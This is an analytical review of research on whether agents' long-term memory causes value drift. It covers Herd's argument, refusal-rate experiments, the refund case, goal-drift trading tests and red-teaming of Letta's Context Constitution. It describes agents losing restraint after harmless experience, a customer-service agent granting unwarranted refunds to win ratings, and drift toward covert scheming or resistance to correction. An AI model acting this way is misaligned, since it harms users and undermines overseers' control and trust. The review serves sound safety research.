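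Even a permanent habit may be harmless. If two fare websites are equally good, it doesn't matter that the agent always uses the same one. It would matter whether the agent habitually asked the user before making a large purchase. But an agent that grades its work by whether the booking went through would give the same score whether it asked or not, and nothing in its memory would show that the user had wanted to be asked.

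## The case that accumulated memory shifts an agent's goals

An agent could score every memory correctly and still drift from what its designers intended. Suppose the booking agent records that purchases go through faster when it doesn't ask the user first. The record contains no error to correct, but an agent that acts on it stops following its instructions. Several experiments have found that agents became less cautious after being given memories of past work. It is less clear whether these agents acquired new goals or only followed the examples in their prompts.

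### Herd's argument

Herd (2025) gave an early and detailed version of the argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and alignment is how well an AI system's aims match what people want from it.

Herd expects agents to have lasting memory because they are much less useful without it. He compares today's models to a person with severe anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which two fields on a form people tend to mix up. An agent without memory also has to repeat the same reasoning each time a problem recurs, and it may not find the solution again. When Herd wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Agents such as OpenClaw now keep lasting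 memory files, so this premise is no longer much in doubt.

His central claim is that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its goals, even if the wording of the goals stays the same. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people. Once it has stored that conclusion, it would apply its old values very differently. The booking agent might similarly conclude that its spending limit exists to prevent waste, so a purchase that saves money needs no approval. The instruction would still be in its prompt, but the agent would interpret it in a way the firm never intended.

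Some changes of this kind are legitimate. Herd mentions a child who becomes vegetarian on realising that meat comes from killing animals. The new diet follows from that fact and a concern the child already had. The question of whether an AI counts as a person is harder, because no observation settles it and two agents with the same training could store opposite answers.

Herd then considers an agent that reflects on its own values and remembers its conclusions. Later reflection builds on those conclusions, so the agent's values might grow more coherent until further reflection no longer changes them. He calls this process value crystallization and its end point reflective stability. Training leaves a model with many loosely defined values, and Herd doesn't claim to know which of them would last. The outcome might depend heavily on the order of the agent's experiences, or it might be predictable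 from the model's starting state. It could be better or worse than what the developers had in mind, and the worry is that nobody would have chosen it.

Herd thinks developers can't easily block the dangerous lessons, because agents learn them the same way they learn useful ones. An agent's memories of which folder reports belong in and how to hide an action both come from doing its work.

His evidence in 2025 was thin. He pointed to chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly helped by ChatGPT's memory feature, and to long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. He said he had neither read these reports closely nor reproduced them. He suggested testing agents with simple memory systems in text-based environments.

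### Replies to Herd

The commenter plex agreed with Herd and went further, calling memory one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd thought this too pessimistic because a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so aligning the model remains useful. But he thought current methods probably don't cover what the agent learns afterwards.

StanislavKrym suggested that an AI trained to obey might work out that its widespread use harms humanity and begin to refuse orders. Herd replied that this was one of many possible end points, and that it is very hard to predict which one an agent would reach. This limits the argument, which gives reasons to expect change but little basis for predicting its direction, so almost any result would fit it.

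Other comments concerned how strongly text memories could affect an agent. Noosphere89 supported Herd's view that agents will need memory, but described learning from the prompt alone as far too weak to matter. If that were right, memories pasted into a prompt would also be too weak to change an agent's goals much. The writer gwern concluded from reports that ChatGPT's new personalisation feature retrieved snippets from a few past sessions and added a written summary of the user. He saw no large effect from it. Raphael Roche, by contrast, had the impression that ChatGPT came to share his values as its memory file filled up. An assistant that had learned what its user likes to hear would give the same impression, whether or not its own values had changed.

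Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* builds on Herd's post. It considers how updates to long-term memory might turn an AI that is aligned when first deployed, or that schemes only occasionally, into a consistent schemer. Scheming here means working covertly towards aims the AI's developers would reject. The experiments so far concern much simpler changes, mostly in how readily an agent carries out a harmful request.

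### Fewer refusals after harmless work

Memories placed in an agent's prompt can substantially change its behavior. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

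This effect is large, but it comes from one model, and the comparison was with a shorter prompt. Long prompts can weaken a model's attention to its instructions, so some of the drop might have come from the prompt's length rather than the content of the strategies.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience from harmless tasks makes agents more likely to carry out harmful instructions. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, such as using shopping sites and forums or doing household chores in a simulation. In one design, where the agent received workflows drawn from a fixed set of past tasks, the rate of harmful actions rose for every model on all three sets of test tasks, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points.

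In the other design, called ReasoningBank, the agent judged its own success after each task and stored lessons from both successes and failures. For five of the models, the researchers also ran a version without lessons and lengthened its system instructions by about the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each agent carried out.

| Model | Browser: no lessons | Browser: lessons | Browser: longer instructions | Household: no lessons | Household: lessons | Household: longer instructions |
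|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

On average, lessons raised the rate from 41.2% to 53.4% on browser tasks and from 23.3% to 29.9% on household tasks. Longer instructions left it nearly unchanged, at 42.6% and 22.7%. Some of the individual increases are small. Claude's was only five of the 100 browser tasks and could easily be chance. But the rate rose in all ten comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance.

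However, the control may understate the harm done by length. GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions, and they included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant lessons of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also had three people examine cases in which an agent acted safely without the retrieved experience and unsafely with it. In most cases, the experience described how to carry out a task. Some of these procedures, such as lighting something in a kitchen, were generally harmless but dangerous in certain settings. Others were generic sequences, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. But in up to 17% of the browser cases and between 18% and 39% of the household cases, the memory mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Those agents had become better at following the instruction,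 but not necessarily more willing to follow it.

The harmful rate rose early and then levelled off without returning to its starting point. In a longer run, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. A plateau would be expected if the effect depends mainly on what is in the prompt. The agent normally retrieved three items at each step, so once the store held a few relevant lessons, adding hundreds more didn't put more of them in the prompt. When the researchers raised the number of items retrieved, the agents became less safe. If the agents' goals had kept shifting with each new experience, the harmful rate would more likely have kept rising.

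### Ratings and refunds

A shift towards a new goal is easier to imagine if memory also records what earned approval. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In these histories, actions that pleased people often went against their interests. In one medical case, past patients had responded well to reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

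With the histories, the seven models tested gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without them, no model gave an unsafe response, so the models could choose the right action. But the researchers had written the histories to favour the wrong action, so the result shows how agents respond to a misleading record, not how often they would create one themselves.

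In a second experiment, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and stored what happened. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

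This is one of the few cases in which researchers can trace a lasting change in behavior to a single memory. It resembles the accidents that start a habit in the toy model, except that the refund did earn a high rating. The agent's memory recorded that rating accurately, but the rating measured the wrong thing. The test had only ten requests, so each one moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and one run can't show how often such collapses happen. By contrast, safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues let models retrain their own weights.

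Telling the agents to treat retrieved memories as reference only and to decide independently lowered the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing 28% of the earlier drop in refusals.

### What happens when the memory is removed

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose memory is misleading from the start. It has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 tasks in which the agent uses tools, such as email, that return misleading or sensitive information. For every case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote memories, some correct and some subtly wrong, which other models and people then checked. Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the agent's answers go into its memory after each round.

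Nine models gave unsafe answers to an average of 76.2% of the first-round questions. To see how much of this came from memory, the researchers retested some of the models without it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Model and task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 50.5 / 71.7 / 66.7 | 85.2 / 91.7 / 89.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 42.6 / 61.1 / 64.8 | 84.2 / 80.5 / 79.6 |
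| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27.3 / 32.3 / 21.2 | 67.0 / 55.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool tasks | 78.3 / 83.1 / 89.2 | 77.1 / 86.9 / 89.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, tool tasks | 77.1 / 84.3 / 88.0 | 78.3 / 80.7 / 84.3 |

Removing the memory greatly changed the results on the questions but had almost no effect on the tool tasks, where the agents were usually unsafe with or without it. When Xie and colleagues replaced their simple store with A-MEM, a system that organises and revises its notes, first-round unsafe behaviour on the tool tasks fell to about 60% for both Qwen models, well below the rate without memory. A-MEM gave no such benefit on the questions, so the effect of memory depends heavily on the task and on how the agent stores its experience.

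In the rounds without memory, each request was independent, so nothing could have accumulated. Unsafe responses on the tool tasks still rose by about eleven points between the first round and the third, so the later requests must have been harder. In the rest of the benchmark, a rise from round to round is therefore evidence of drift only if it exceeds the rise without memory.

Comparing runs within the same round avoids this problem. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, and this feedback also went into memory. By the third round of questions, the average unsafe rate was 85.5% with the feedback and 75.2% without it. Biased approval therefore appears to push agents further in the direction it rewards, by about ten percentage points over two rounds.

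Xie and colleagues then gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories. On first-round questions, where agents could also search the web, the average unsafe rate fell from 76.2% to 38.3%, compared with 55.5% when the prompt only contained safety guidelines. On the tool tasks, where agents had no web search, it fell from 75.6% to 68.5%. With both tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate on first-round questions was 19.0%, lower than its 27.3% without any memory, although web search may account for part of the difference.

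### How selection could remove caution

Memory might also change an agent through what it loses. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for keeping memories as

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ}

where M is the memory store, q is a task, s is the strategy the agent used, r is the measure of success and δ is the pass mark. The agent keeps any strategy that succeeds well enough. The rule sets no condition on how the strategy succeeded, so an unsafe shortcut qualifies as easily as a careful method.

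Cheng and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case, such shortcuts could fill almost the whole store. For that to happen, shortcuts would have to succeed more often than careful methods, which the rule alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose shortcuts make up 5% of memories and pass 90% of the time, while careful methods pass 80% of the time. If the agent draws each new batch of strategies in proportion to those that passed in the last batch, the ratio of shortcuts to careful methods grows by a factor of 90/80 per batch. Shortcuts would reach half of the store after 25 batches and 95% after 50. If both kinds passed equally often, shortcuts would stay at 5%. A store that keeps its old entries would change more slowly.

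To test whether safety declines, Cheng and colleagues had agents work through harmless problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use. After each task, the agent was told whether its final answer was right. Separate questions measured safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness. With existing memory methods, task performance generally improved but trustworthiness declined overall, though it fluctuated and the pattern differed between subjects. Inflated grades can't explain this decline, because the feedback was accurate.

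Warnings are especially likely to be lost under this kind of selection. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a memory that forbids running a user's code outside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. This memory has little relevance to most tasks, so a system that keeps what improves performance will gradually drop it. The agent then has no record that the rule existed, and someone outside has to restore it. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it.

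Chen and Cheng's forgetting formula, which protects memories that the agent often retrieves, shows how large the disadvantage could be. Suppose that over 200 bookings, the agent retrieves a tip about cheap fares 59 times and a warning about large purchases twice. If the two memories are equally old and have the same value, the warning's forgetting score is (1 + 59)/(1 + 2), or 20, times as high. The agent would therefore forget the warning first, even though preventing one mistake might be worth more than all the cheap fares.

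Success labels can make this worse, because a warning works by preventing an action. Suppose the booking agent scores itself on completed bookings. If it asks before a large purchase and the user says no, it would rate that episode as a failure and the unapproved purchases as successes.

A similar loss can occur when an agent summarizes a conversation that has grown too long for the prompt. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that these summaries tend to drop rules specific to one deployment but keep broad norms. The booking agent's spending limit is a deployment-specific rule. Safety tests mostly cover broad norms, so an agent could lose such a rule and still pass them. However, the rules in this study were part of the current conversation, not entries that the agent had scored and stored.

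Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that agents refused less often after harmless work. Loss of warnings can't explain this drop, because the agents had no cautionary memories to lose. Their caution came from the models' training, and memories about getting things done outweighed it. Zhao and colleagues also tested adding experience from 50 harmful tasks. When these memories showed the agent refusing the tasks, most of the rise in unsafe behaviour disappeared, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. No published experiment seems to have started with a store full of warnings and measured how fast task-based selection removes them.

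### Changed goals or imitation

Few of these agents scored their own memories. The ReasoningBank agents came closest, since they judged whether they had succeeded, but Zhao and colleagues didn't vary those judgements to measure their effect. Simulated users supplied the ratings in the refund experiment and the feedback in MemEvoBench, and the agent in TAME received the true outcome. None of the agents rated how much it liked an experience. Together, the studies show that stored text can change what an agent does, but they leave the effect of self-assigned scores almost untested. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may treat their memories more critically.

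Removing an agent's memory can't show whether its goals had changed. The weights of these agents stayed fixed, so removing the memory restores the original agent, whether the memory had given it a new goal or only an example to copy.

Much of the evidence is consistent with agents imitating their memories. Agents refused more when given memories of refusing and acted more when given memories of acting, and the effect grew with the number of examples in the prompt. A single sentence telling agents to treat memories as reference material undid part of the damage, which would be surprising if they had adopted new aims.

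Literal copying doesn't explain everything, however. The coding agent's strategies came from repairing software, yet it then complied with requests for malicious code, which nothing in its memory described. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread in eight models. Stored preferences, such as a user's impatience or concern about cost, changed the tool settings agents chose in situations where those preferences didn't apply. The settings were worse in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. These agents applied a general tendency to new situations, though it was the user's tendency and not one they had developed themselves.

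The coding agent's change meets the definition of value drift. The agent refused less often, its designers didn't intend this, no new evidence justified it, and the change would last as long as the strategies stayed in the prompt. But the agent was still doing what users asked, so the change is better described as a loss of restraint than as a new goal.

The refund agent is the best candidate for having acquired a new goal, since it may have begun to pursue high ratings. It may instead have been repeating an action that had gone well in its records. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that the next customer gives low ratings to anyone who offers a refund. An agent pursuing ratings would stop offering refunds, while one copying its records would probably continue. Researchers could also disable refunds. An agent pursuing ratings would then look for another way to get them, such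 as flattery or an undeserved discount, even with no record of this working before.

Testing Herd's argument would require a different experiment. Shao and colleagues suspect that their agents relied on past experience with too little critical reflection, whereas the process Herd describes begins with an agent reflecting on its values and remembering its conclusions. None of these experiments included that step. Researchers could start many copies of one agent with the same memory, give them the same tasks in different orders, and let only half of them reflect on their values and store the conclusions, perhaps in an identity profile. All the copies would answer the same questions about values at regular intervals. If only the reflecting copies changed, reflection would be the likely cause. If those copies also ended up with very different values, the order of their experiences would have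 determined what they came to value, whereas if they converged, the model's training would probably have determined it.

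## The case that trained values hold and curated memory helps

Those who doubt that memory causes drift expect copies of one agent to come to value roughly the same things despite different histories. That result would mean memory matters less than Herd fears. They think a model's training counts for more than anything memory adds, changes in behaviour level off instead of building up, and well-kept memory makes an agent steadier. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others. For example, an agent's behaviour might level off only after it has become much less cautious.

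### Agents that keep an assigned goal

Much of the evidence on how firmly agents keep to their goals comes from tests of goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) gave each agent a goal, such as keeping emissions low among the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards a rival goal, such as profit, without directly ordering it to switch. No stock served both goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was following.

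The drift score compares each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. When the prompt just stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if that goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal.

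In a harder test, the agent first pursued the rival goal as a step towards its main goal, then had to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters (more than 90,000 tokens) on the rival goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at not buying more of them.

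Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the agent's work on the rival goal with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they filled the history with examples of the agent replying in random strings, drift grew with the number of examples. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own past replies. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the copying seen in agents with stored memories.

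### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each with and without extended reasoning. They measured drift from the agent's current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

Here S is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the amount in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent scores 0 with all its money in the right stocks, 1 with all of it in the wrong stocks, and 0.2 with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones. Because the score reflects only the present portfolio, an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

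Menon and colleagues instructed agents to maximise profit for 30 rounds while messages urged them to care about the environment. Every newer model stayed at zero drift, apart from small fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The other models then received, as their own history, a 30-round run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and each continued for ten more rounds under the same pressure. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further away from it. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, so a small change in the history could determine whether an agent recovered.

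A longer version produced more failures. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 rounds minimising emissions as a temporary goal, then continued for ten more after it should have switched to profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. It looks more like inertia than a change in the agents' goals, though, since their new investments were correct.

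Agents could also stick too closely to their past behaviour after a legitimate change of goal. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually did too when it could reason first.

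These failures depended on the setting. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. When models took over a drifted run there, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may have made the correct action easier to find.

### Why both sides can use these results

The trading tests support the view that training matters. The newer models withstood pressure that had made GPT-4o-mini drift, and two of them recovered even from a bad history, so newer training appears to have made agents more reliable. The models that Menon and colleagues tested are now well behind the current leaders, so the ability to recover may since have become common.

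The same tests support Herd's side because changing only the history made several models abandon a goal they had otherwise kept. A memory store also puts a record of past actions into the prompt. If that record contains drift, a model that behaves well from a clean start may continue the drift.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents with persistent memory. The models received a complete transcript of 30 rounds, whereas an agent usually retrieves a few short notes, which offer a weaker pattern to copy. The test also used a run that had already drifted, so it can't show how often an agent would drift that far on its own. But a memory store can bring back a bad example in every new session, while the trading history ended with the simulation.

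Neither study directly tests trained values, because both gave agents their goals in the prompt. Arike and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their observations suggests that training can work against an assigned goal. Messages caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an email explaining that higher profits would help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand for profit.

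In the emergency room, models were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round. Most of the newer models still followed the insurance rule, so any trained concern for the patients was too weak to override the instruction, at least in a simulation. Keeping a goal under pressure therefore shows that training has made a model follow instructions reliably, but it doesn't show that the model's trained values would override instructions in its memory.

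Instruction-following doesn't fully explain the results. When the system prompt and a later user message gave opposite goals, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had readily adopted drift elsewhere. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet they had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt changed. A model's response to one direct conflict therefore poorly predicts its response to a long history.

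### Does drift level off?

Small changes in an agent's behaviour, even in random directions, will carry it away from its starting point over time unless something pulls it back. If something does, its behaviour will fluctuate around a stable level.

A random walk is the simplest model without such a pull. At each step, drift changes by a random amount from wherever the last step left it. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes four times as many steps to go twice as far.

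*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* contains neither a diffusion model nor a simulation, although Chu (2026) attributes a model of this type to it in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. According to Chu, the paper treats alignment drift as random diffusion, at a rate set by how varied the agent's experiences are, and its simulations show significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions. The cited paper does not support that figure.

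*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far stored text can move from the original record, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most T × ε. If the system checks its memory against an unaltered log every N rewrites, and each check leaves only a small error, the limit stays near N × ε however long the agent runs.

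For example, suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most 0.01. After 200 rewrites, the upper limit on the total error is 2, which is the largest distance the measure allows, so the limit is no longer informative. With a check every 50 rewrites, the limit stays at about 0.5 plus any error the checks leave behind. The real error could be much lower than these limits. In this model, only the checks reduce the error.

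The theorem also concerns the accuracy of memories, which can worsen while the agent's goals stay the same. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. Repeated summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent, still trying to please the user, suggests ghost pepper wings. Lam and colleagues expect unchecked memories to drift at a roughly constant rate. They propose testing this over more than 100 turns but report no results.

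### The evidence for an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, do assume a restoring force. They write drift as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η − δ

where g is the systematic change at the current level of drift, η is random noise and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g becomes negative when drift is high, the process settles near an equilibrium, the level at which the expected change is zero.

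The experiments measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The reference model was GPT-4.1.

In one task, Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. They fitted a straight line, change = a + bD, to the change in drift from one turn to the next, where D is the current drift. Every b in the study was negative, which means that high drift tended to fall. The predicted change is zero at the equilibrium, −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

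This is weaker evidence for a restoring force than it seems, because eight turns give only seven changes, and short random walks also tend to produce negative slopes. Suppose a walk moves up or down by 1 on each coin toss, and we record three positions. The fitted slope is 0 if the two moves go the same way and −2 if they go opposite ways, so it averages −1 even though nothing pulls the walk back. Longer series reduce this bias, but seven changes are too few to remove it.

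One of the fits contradicts an equilibrium. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −2.444. Taken literally, this means a model that started 1 point above its equilibrium would be 1.44 points below it on the next turn and 2.09 above it on the one after, with the swings continuing to grow. More likely, seven noisy changes are too few to give a precise estimate.

A stable divergence is also hard to interpret. A Llama model would differ from GPT-4.1 on the first turn, before any drift could occur, so a high but stable divergence may mostly reflect the difference between the two models. Dongre and colleagues study only drift in how a model uses its context, which they distinguish from drift in its values. Their agents had no memory that lasted beyond the conversation.

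The evidence on reminders is mixed. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, reminders at turns four and seven lowered average divergence by 6–12%, and another model rated the responses as better aligned with the goal. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as consistently downward.

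### What would tell the models apart

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which drift speeds up. In its simulations, a stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. This acceleration implies that each change makes the next one larger. But the figures come from simulations, not running agents, so they illustrate that assumption without supporting it.

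*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports how far language models' values drifted when they interacted with extremist agents. After one round, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved 2.534 points towards the extremists' values, nearly as far as agents running on three other models. The Claude agents then largely moved back. Among those that weren't extremists themselves, drift fell by about 70%, from 2.455 to 0.738. Moving away and then returning is better evidence of a restoring force than never moving would be. It also suggests that the force came from something specific to the model, such as its training.

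The same study found different patterns in other scenarios. During a simulated financial crisis, drift rose steadily over all five rounds. In a scenario about public opinion during an epidemic, more than 96% of the final drift appeared in the first round. No single model of drift describes all of these patterns, and five rounds are too few to show whether the steady rise would have stopped.

A calculation shows why longer tests are necessary. The table gives an agent's typical distance from its starting point if random changes have a typical size of 1 per step and a restoring force removes 1% or 10% of the accumulated drift at each step. The distance is the standard deviation across many copies of the agent.

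| Steps | No restoring force | 1% removed per step | 10% removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 7.1 | 2.3 |

After eight steps, a weak restoring force is almost impossible to distinguish from none. After 1,000 steps, the difference is more than fourfold.

Behaviour that levels off does not prove that a restoring force exists, because in the toy model of habit each agent's behaviour also settles, at a level that early accidents largely determine. To test for a restoring force, researchers would have to disturb the agents on purpose. They could plant the same misleading memories in half of a large group of copies, give every copy the same long series of ordinary tasks, and measure the gap between the two halves. The average gap would remain in a random walk, close under a restoring force, and widen under self-reinforcing drift.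 Repeating this with older agents would test the habit model, in which a disturbance of the same size matters less the more experience an agent has.

Fixed weights and a fixed system prompt could pull an agent back when its behavior drifts, since both are present at every step. But the memory store keeps changing, and it may shift the behavior the agent returns to. That would fit the plateau in harmful actions that Zhao and colleagues found.

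### Memory as a record of commitments

Reading a record of good past conduct may help an agent keep its goal. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue trading histories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced. At every history length they tried, it drifted less than it did after its own histories. Most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini still drifted far more than Claude did, but the consistent direction suggests that Claude's histories helped.

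Letta, a company that sells software for running agents with lasting memory, has published a set of principles called the Context Constitution. Under these principles, an agent should see itself as continuing over time and treat its memories as its own experience, using them as evidence of its past decisions, preferences and relationships. Letta argues that an agent that expects to end with the current reply has no reason to keep its commitments or learn from its mistakes, because it doesn't see the agent that will face the consequences as itself.

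Suppose a user insists that a booking agent agreed last month to stop asking before large purchases. If the agent trusts its records, it can check what it agreed to, but if it dismisses them as someone else's notes, it may accept the user's version.

Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026) describes a test of 17 such principles. Each agent received a stored persona, memories and a searchable message history. Another model then spent up to 20 turns trying to make the agent disown the principles, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the agent had done so. Every model went through six conversations for each principle, both with and without instructions from Letta that reinforced a lasting identity.

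Newer models generally did better, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. In one conversation, the user argued that the agent's general knowledge was a better guide to their past work than its archive. Opus refused to stop using the archive, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed to. Letta's instructions reduced violations for every model, though the agents could still give in after long pressure. Nearly all the models failed on the principle that they exist beyond the present conversation.

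Letta's test measures how agents talk about their memories. It doesn't measure whether those memories keep their behaviour stable, or whether agents that identify with their memory keep more commitments or make fewer mistakes. Some of the statements counted as violations may have been accurate. One Opus 4.7 agent eventually denied that its past self had written its memories through real conversations, and it was right, because Letta had written the scenario and inserted the memories. Letta also has a commercial interest in agents that identify with their memory.

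Letta's advice also conflicts with the evidence on misleading memories. Shao and colleagues made agents safer by telling them to treat memories only as reference material, whereas Letta wants agents to give memories more authority. Both could be right for different kinds of memories. A memory that the user set a spending limit is good evidence that the limit exists, but a memory that skipping the approval step went well doesn't show that skipping it is allowed. An agent could rely on its memory for what people agreed while questioning whether its past actions are worth repeating.

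Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. If its goals are wrong to begin with, a strong sense of continuity could make them harder to change.

### When self-judged experience helps

ReasoningBank offers a more practical argument for curated memory. Its agent judges the outcomes of its own tasks and stores lessons from them, so it can learn without an answer key.

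This works only if most of the agent's judgements are right. If an agent succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and its judge passes a share g of the successes and a share f of the failures, then the share of its apparent successes that are real is

sg / (sg + (1 − s)f)

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time. If a judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, 90% of the successes recorded in memory are real. On database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues measured a judge that passed 90% of successes and 76% of failures. At those rates, only 54% of the recorded successes would be real, barely more than the 50% the agent would get by storing every attempt as a success.

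Difficult tasks make this worse. If the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, 31% of the successes recorded in memory are really failures, even with the stricter judge. In a system like ReasoningBank, each such mistake means the agent stores a bad method as a good one and misses the warning it could have learned from the failure. Self-judged memory is therefore most reliable where the agent already performs well or can check its work, for example by running a program.

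Even an accurate judge would pass the booking agent's unapproved purchases if it checked only whether the task was completed. A design like ReasoningBank could therefore help with ordinary work and still make agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks, as Zhao and colleagues found.

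## Whether the score or the stored text does the damage

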